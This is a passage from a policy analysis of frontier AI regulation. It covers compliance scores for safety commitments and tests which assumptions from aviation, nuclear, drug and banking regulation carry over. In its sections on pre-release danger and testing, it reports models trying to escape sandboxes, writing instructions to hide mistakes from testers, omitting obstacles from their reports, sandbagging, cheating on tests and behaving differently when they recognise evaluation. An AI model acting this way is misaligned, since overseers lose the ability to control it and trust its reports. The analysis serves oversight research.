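| Advance AI safety research (White House) | No | No | Usually | 12 of 16 |
| Red-team all the listed risks (White House) | Mostly | No | No | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats (White House) | Yes | No | No | 1 or 2 of 16 |
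| Help citizens understand AI (White House) | No | No | Usually | 0 of 16 |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12 of 20 |
| Publish a training-data summary, before fines (EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 of 6 leading providers |
| Publish a training-data summary, at the start of enforcement (EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 39 summaries found, at least 20 missing |

Among the White House promises, those without a public product score lowest, apart from the one to help citizens understand AI. Vague wording doesn't affect scores consistently, since almost any research can meet a promise to advance AI safety. Deadlines don't clearly help either, because every company reported its models' capabilities without one. The table's rows are only examples, and they mix years, companies and scorers, so they can't show how much any one feature matters.

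Two comparisons within the table are more informative because they hold most factors constant. One is between reporting capabilities and reporting safety evaluations, which belong to the same White House commitment. The same researchers scored the same companies on both, and both lead to a public document, but three times as many companies reported capabilities as reported safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a list of capabilities helps to sell a model, whereas safety tests cost money and may reveal a problem.

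The two EU rows also make a useful comparison. The duty to publish a training-data summary was clear, dated and public from the start, but the leading providers ignored it until they could be fined. When a rule requires a company to publish something, outsiders can see if it fails to, but a company that would lose by publishing may still not comply without the threat of a penalty.

### Three explanations for a high score

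A high score could mean that the commitment changed what companies do. It could also mean that the signatories were already doing what they promised, or that the scorer could see only what companies choose to publish.

Several companies published their first frameworks in the days around the Seoul deadline, which is some evidence that promises change behaviour. The promise seems at least to have affected when they published, though some might have published later anyway.

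The White House scores look more like the result of selection. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, so a two-month head start can't explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. The White House presumably also approached the most advanced developers first, which had the largest safety teams.

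The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes advice on keeping such commitments, which may have helped its members. But companies that take the commitments seriously may also be more likely to join.

A promise can look effective even if it changes nothing, because the companies that sign may be mostly those that already do what it requires. Suppose ten companies already test their models for dangerous capabilities and ten don't. If eight of the first ten sign a promise to test, along with two of the others, 80% of signatories test and only 20% of non-signatories do, even though the promise hasn't changed any company's behavior. Rules that demand very little can create the same illusion, as Downs and colleagues argued about treaties.

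Comparing signatories with similar companies that didn't sign reduces this problem, but there are few such pairs. Of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not. None of the three has published a framework, so signing made no visible difference among them, though three companies are far too few to settle the question.

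The problem of visibility can be written as a simple formula. Let *c* be the share of companies that keep a promise, and *v* the share of those companies that publish proof. If nobody publishes false proof, the score is

*S* = *c* × *v*.

When the promise is to publish something, *v* is 1, so the score equals the true rate of compliance. When the conduct is hidden, the score can be much lower than the true rate. A score of 20% for protecting model weights could mean that every company protects them and a fifth of them publish proof, that only a fifth protect them and all of those publish proof, or something in between, such as half protecting them and 40% of those publishing proof. No one can tell from public documents which is true, so the gap between visible and hidden promises in the table may reflect differences in how often compliant companies publish proof (*v*) more than differences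 in compliance (*c*).

### A comparison that could separate them

Researchers could remove most of the selection effect by comparing models that the same company released shortly before and shortly after 2 August 2025, when the EU duty began. Under the EU's transition rules, models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Any general tendency of the company to be open would affect both groups.

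Suppose researchers found summaries for 4 of 20 older models (20%) and 15 of 20 newer ones (75%). That would suggest that the duty raised publication by about 55 percentage points. If the two shares were about the same, the companies would either have published summaries without the duty or have decided to cover their older models early.

Companies may also document new models better because customers care more about them. To check this, researchers could compare how often companies published a document that the law doesn't require for each of the two groups. If that share were 10 percentage points higher for the newer models, the estimated effect of the duty would fall to about 45 points. Companies don't seem to have avoided the rule by releasing models early, which supports the comparison. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began.

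This would still measure only what companies publish. Someone with access to a company's records would have to score the same promises that outsiders score from public documents to learn about undisclosed conduct. If companies follow good practices without disclosing them, the scores based on internal records would be much higher than those based on public documents. Dated logs and approvals could also show whether a practice began before or after the rule.

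The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could supply some of this evidence, but auditors would need to record when each practice started, which the law apparently doesn't require. Developers below the $500 million revenue threshold could serve as a comparison group, since the heaviest duties don't apply to them. If a practice spread from 60% to 90% of large developers and from 50% to 70% of small ones, the law could account for about 10 of the 30 points gained among large developers.

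There are only five or six large developers, though, so if one company changed its practice, the result would move by almost 20 points. Histories of what each company did and when would probably be more informative than the averages.

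## Where comparisons with other regulated industries fail

Because there are so few frontier developers to study, legislators and researchers have borrowed tools from industries with longer records. Aviation has the best-known model of incident reporting, and evaluators who work inside an AI company resemble the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. These tools work in their original industries because of certain facts about aircraft, reactors, medicines and banks. Not all of those facts are true of frontier AI, and some are less true of the original industries than people assume.

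### A product that stays the same after approval

An aviation regulator approves a design, and every aircraft of that type must match it. A medicines regulator approves a particular formula, manufacturing process and set of uses. The approval remains relevant years later because people are still using what the regulator examined.

A frontier developer can change the instructions, tools and safeguards around a model without retraining it, and it usually releases a new model within months. The new model can be less safe in some respects. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI also had to adjust how GPT-6.2 Astra refuses high-risk requests, because the model had become easier to jailbreak.

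Even a routine software update can do a lot of damage. In *Navigating AI Compliance*, Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2024) examined eleven compliance failures for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. One involved CrowdStrike, a security company that often updates its software several times a day. In July 2024, a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled over 7,000 flights in five days. CrowdStrike appears to have checked this update less rigorously because earlier ones had gone well.

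Aircraft software also changes, but an airline can't install new flight-control software until the regulator, or somebody acting for it, has approved the change. Medicines can turn out to be dangerous after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after it went on sale in the United States, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. But drug companies must keep reporting side effects for as long as they sell a medicine.

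Medical software may be the closest model for AI. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers get a device approved together with a plan that lists the changes they may make and how they will test each one. Changes within the plan need no new approval. Under a similar plan, a frontier developer might tighten a model's refusals immediately, rerun certain tests before giving the model new tools, and treat a model that has had further training as a new one. An inspector could compare digital fingerprints to check that the weights in service are the ones testers examined. The fingerprints wouldn't cover the model's instructions and safeguards, so the developer would also have to keep a dated record of those.

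### Danger that begins at release

Most people encounter an aircraft or a medicine only once it is on sale, so the main approval comes just before the sale. Regulators also control earlier stages. A company needs permission to build a reactor, long before it loads fuel. A drug company needs permission to begin human trials, and the first trial usually involves fewer than 100 volunteers. An uncertified aircraft can fly only under a special permit, with only essential crew aboard and away from crowded areas.

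Before release, these industries can mostly rely on containment. The people at risk are largely those who agreed to take part, such as test pilots and volunteers. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation, and the barrier that should have protected it was software that the agents could break.

OpenAI has also described trouble with an unreleased model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured, according to a statement that thezvi quotes. OpenAI had trained the model to keep going, and when it reached the limits of its sandbox, it sometimes tried to get out. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, wrote instructions telling future versions how to hide mistakes from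 testers. In remarks that thezvi reproduces, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

A model that helps with research could also do harm that outlasts the model. In its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI considers the possibility that a model could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments, and that the company would then rely on this false information when building the next model. OpenAI doesn't say this has happened.

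Release matters a great deal for misuse, because criminals can't use a model that only the company can reach unless somebody steals it. The assumption that danger begins at release fails for loss of control, which can begin as soon as a capable model has tools and a network connection. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California treats the stage before release as a danger to the public.

A regulator could license the laboratory as well as the product. Under the licence, someone outside the project would try to break through the barriers around a risky run before it began. The licence would also have to require monitoring, because firms are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. Applying these requirements to every experiment would burden researchers for little benefit, so they would need a threshold based on the model's capabilities and tools.

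### Tests that predict conduct in service

Frontier models can often distinguish a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model may therefore behave differently in a safety test from how it behaves with a customer. Aircraft testing doesn't have this problem, because a wing that bears a load in a test rig will bear the same load in flight. Drug trials have a similar problem, because patients and doctors may act differently if they know who is getting the real medicine, so trials often hide this from them.

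Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed the models records of conversations and coding sessions of both kinds and asked which were which. Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

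The score depends partly on which model produced the records. For example, every judge that Li and colleagues compared rated Claude Opus 4.5's work as more lifelike than other models' work. Li and colleagues corrected for this, but their study measures only whether models can recognise a test, and a model that recognises one might not change its behaviour.

#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

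The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported that the model generally behaved unusually well once it recognised a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognition, it sometimes misbehaved more, though it still did at least as well as its predecessors. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do.

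In the latest measurements, from November 2026, the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), six OpenAI models mentioned being tested in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

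A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

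The studies may disagree because some models guess the purpose of a test correctly and others guess wrongly, so recognizing a test can have a large effect in individual cases and almost none on average. If so, regulators can't simply assume that test results are too optimistic and subtract a margin, because the error can go either way.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. A law that makes release depend on a test result would need to specify what happens when the evaluator can't provide one.

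Tests of what a model can do are more reliable than tests of how it will behave, provided the model tries. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that a model might "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on a human's instructions or of its own accord. The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra were hard to reconcile. One outside group found large improvements, while two leading experts found the model weak at thinking up threats. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, but the evaluators may also have measured different things.

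#### Cars that recognised a test

The car industry has already dealt with products that can detect when they are being tested. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to clean their exhaust fully only when they detected the conditions of an official emissions test. On the road, some released up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as US law allowed. Researchers discovered the gap by measuring emissions with portable instruments while driving the cars, and the EU later added road tests to its approval procedure.

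Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that detected emissions tests, and investigators could find it, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. Li and colleagues note that training for capability alone led OpenAI's o3 to reason about how it would be graded. Even an honest developer may therefore submit a model whose test results are misleading.

The equivalent of a road test would be to measure the model in real use, or in tests it can't distinguish from real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) checks how realistic safety tests are by comparing how often the developer's model, Beam, mentioned being tested during them with how often it did so in ordinary use. The rates were about the same except in a jailbreak test, so realistic tests are possible for at least some models. The report concedes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning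 it. OpenAI also warns that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

Developers can also build tests from real failures. OpenAI did this after pausing internal use of its long-running model, and it reports that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in service. No outsider appears to have confirmed this. A regulator could go further and grant temporary approval, which a model would keep only if monitoring showed that its behaviour in service matched its test results. Medicines regulators sometimes approve drugs on similar terms. But such approval would rely on monitoring, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the UK's AI Security Institute had expected.

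### Accident rates from frequent small failures

Large airliners have about one accident per million flights, and airlines make tens of millions of flights a year. Aviation regulators can therefore tell whether safety is improving. They also learn from cracked parts and near misses, which are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

Small failures are common in frontier AI. The AI Security Institute found that five models cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs in its cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, enough runs to estimate its true rate in that test at between about 11% and 17%. But that estimate applies only to that kind of task under those conditions.

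To calculate a failure rate for real use, outsiders would need the number of failures and the number of tasks or hours in which one could have occurred. Companies publish neither in full. Engadget reported that OpenAI described six incidents when it introduced its framework for misalignment reports, and conceded that it had been publishing such disclosures less often than it would like. Outsiders can't calculate a rate for the more than 80 losses of control in California's complaint either, because nobody has said publicly how many test runs produced them.

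Even a complete record of small failures couldn't directly establish the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose each large training run has a probability *p* of causing one, and *n* runs have passed without any. An observer can be 95% confident that the probability is below *p* once

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly *n* ≥ 3/*p*.

The industry would need about 3,000 runs without a catastrophe to show that the risk per run is below one in 1,000. At 50 large runs a year, that would take 60 years, and the models would have changed completely by then.

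Nuclear power has a similar problem, since serious reactor accidents are rare. Engineers therefore estimate how often each pump, valve and backup generator fails, then calculate which combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in 100, all three fail together one time in a million.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards gives the chance that they all fail only if they fail independently. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the cables, which disabled several safety systems at once. A capable AI model could be a much worse common cause of failure. If three barriers each fail one time in 100, and the skill that gets a model past one always gets it past the other two, the chance that all three fail is one in 100 instead of one in a million.

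Developers could still make better use of their small failures. If they agreed on what counts as a loss of control and reported the number of cases per thousand runs, a regulator could compare companies and see trends. Testers could also attack all of a developer's safeguards together, because testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal a shared weakness. None of this would give regulators an accident rate for catastrophes, so they would still have to rely on judgement when setting rules for them.

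### A regulator that can hire comparable expertise

A nuclear inspector can know a reactor about as well as the people who run it, because the technology is decades old and universities teach it. Knowledge of frontier models is newer, and much of it stays inside a few companies that pay very well.

A regulator with too few staff to do all the checking itself usually lets the company do some of it. Aviation regulators do this too, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how it can go wrong.

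#### How the FAA lost track of a change

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and in some situations the aircraft tended to pitch up. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the FAA, under a delegation system the agency had used for decades.

According to an early safety analysis, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training later told investigators that they had not known. In the version that went into service, a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS, and many pilots didn't know the system existed.

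Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS, an automated flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months. Tkeshelashvili and Saade conclude that the FAA had delegated too much of the certification to Boeing. They also fault Boeing for underestimating the system's danger and not adequately informing pilots and regulators about it.

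Delegation can't be the whole explanation, because the FAA had relied on it for decades while flying became much safer. In this case, the regulator was unable to notice that a late change had made an earlier analysis out of date. Frontier AI is more exposed to this failure because a developer can change a model shortly before release, and under SB 53 the developer itself writes the safety analysis, runs the tests and summarises the results. A regulator with few experts could have them focus on what has changed since the developer's analysis and leave more of the routine testing to the company.

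Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can hire people who understand frontier models. Two of its researchers helped write *EvalDetectBench*, and it regularly tests leading models before their release. But the institute has no power to enforce rules on developers, and it would be hard for California, Illinois, New York and the European Commission each to build an equivalent.

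The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, and AI regulators could likewise charge developers enough to pay competitive salaries. They could also share one technical institute. Higher pay would help regulators recruit experts, but it wouldn't quickly create more of them, and qualified auditors are already scarce.

### Many firms, so that one can close

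American regulators often close a small failing bank on a Friday and move its customers to another bank by Monday. The threat of closure is credible because the United States has more than 4,000 banks and does not depend on any single small one.

Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers. If five companies had equal shares of the market and one had to close, each of the others would need 25% more computing capacity to take on its customers. Hospitals and businesses that had built their systems around its models would have to rebuild those systems. A government might also protect the company as a national asset.

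The largest banks are just as hard to close. Lehman Brothers, once the fourth-largest US investment bank, went bankrupt in September 2008 and contributed to a worldwide downturn. Since then, regulators have required the most important banks to hold extra capital and to write "living wills", which are plans for winding them down without a public rescue. These plans haven't removed the problem. When Credit Suisse nearly failed in 2023, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take it over.

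Aviation regulators have a better option, because they can stop a product without closing the company that makes it. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, so the United States could hardly have closed Boeing. It grounded the MAX instead, and airlines flew other aircraft. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, the FAA barred Boeing from increasing MAX production.

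The same approach looks feasible for frontier AI. Customers would often have a substitute, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored almost the same on a capability index that thezvi cites. OpenAI has also paused some of its work without collapsing. It interrupted Astra's training for two weeks and suspended internal use of its long-running model until it had built new safeguards. OpenAI chose to make these pauses and chose when to make them, so they are weaker evidence about what would happen if a regulator ordered one.

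A law could make such orders credible by requiring each developer to keep an older approved version of its model ready for customers. A regulator could then withdraw the newest version without cutting off customers. This wouldn't work if the older version had the same fault.

### Rules that outlast the technology

Since 1962, the US has required drug companies to prove their medicines work. American reactors have renewable 40-year licences, and most use designs from the 1960s and 1970s. Regulators in these industries can spend years on a rule and still expect to use it for decades.

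Tests for frontier AI can go out of date before anyone uses them. The AI Security Institute spent five months building and securing its hardest cyberattack test, a simulation of a company network with sensitive research. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The institute said it "was solved the first time we used it", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The simulated network had no human defenders, so a real company might have been harder to break into. But if a law had used that test as its standard, it would have stopped distinguishing between the best models on the first day.

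New kinds of risk also appear between legislative sessions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that California would still have to respond to AI that automates AI research. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI has already released its first model that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Banking rules have the same weakness, because banks invent products and transactions to get around them. Lehman used an accounting manoeuvre called Repo 105 to take assets off its balance sheet temporarily, which made it look less indebted than it was. International capital rules for banks appeared in 1988, and governments had agreed on two major revisions by 2010. The second revision came only after the financial crisis exposed the weaknesses of the first revision.

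Duties to keep records, report incidents and tell the truth about safety don't depend on the technology, so they will still make sense for whatever models developers build next. The laws behind California's suit against OpenAI are far older than frontier AI. Legislators could put such duties in the statute and leave compute thresholds, required tests and security controls to an agency that can change them within weeks. The agency would need the expertise to choose these requirements well, and companies would be less certain about what they must do next year.

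### How the seven assumptions fare

None of the assumptions holds unchanged for frontier AI. The table lists an assumption as failing if regulators would do better to plan without it than to try to make it true.

| Verdict | Assumption | What could repair or replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | None | |
| Holds with changes | The product stays the same after approval | Approval of a model together with a plan for changing it, and a record of every change |
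| Holds with changes | Frequent small failures yield accident rates | Shared definitions and counts of use; catastrophes would still need judgement |
| Holds with changes | The regulator can hire comparable expertise | Fees from developers, a shared technical institute, and close checks on late changes |
| Holds with changes | Rules outlast the technology | General duties in the statute, with technical details that an agency can update quickly |
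| Fails | Danger begins at release | Licences for laboratories, with tested containment and monitoring during training and internal use |
| Fails | A test predicts conduct in service | Temporary approval that depends on monitoring in real use, and new tests built from observed failures |
| Fails | One firm can close without national cost | Orders that halt a model or an activity, with an older approved version in reserve |
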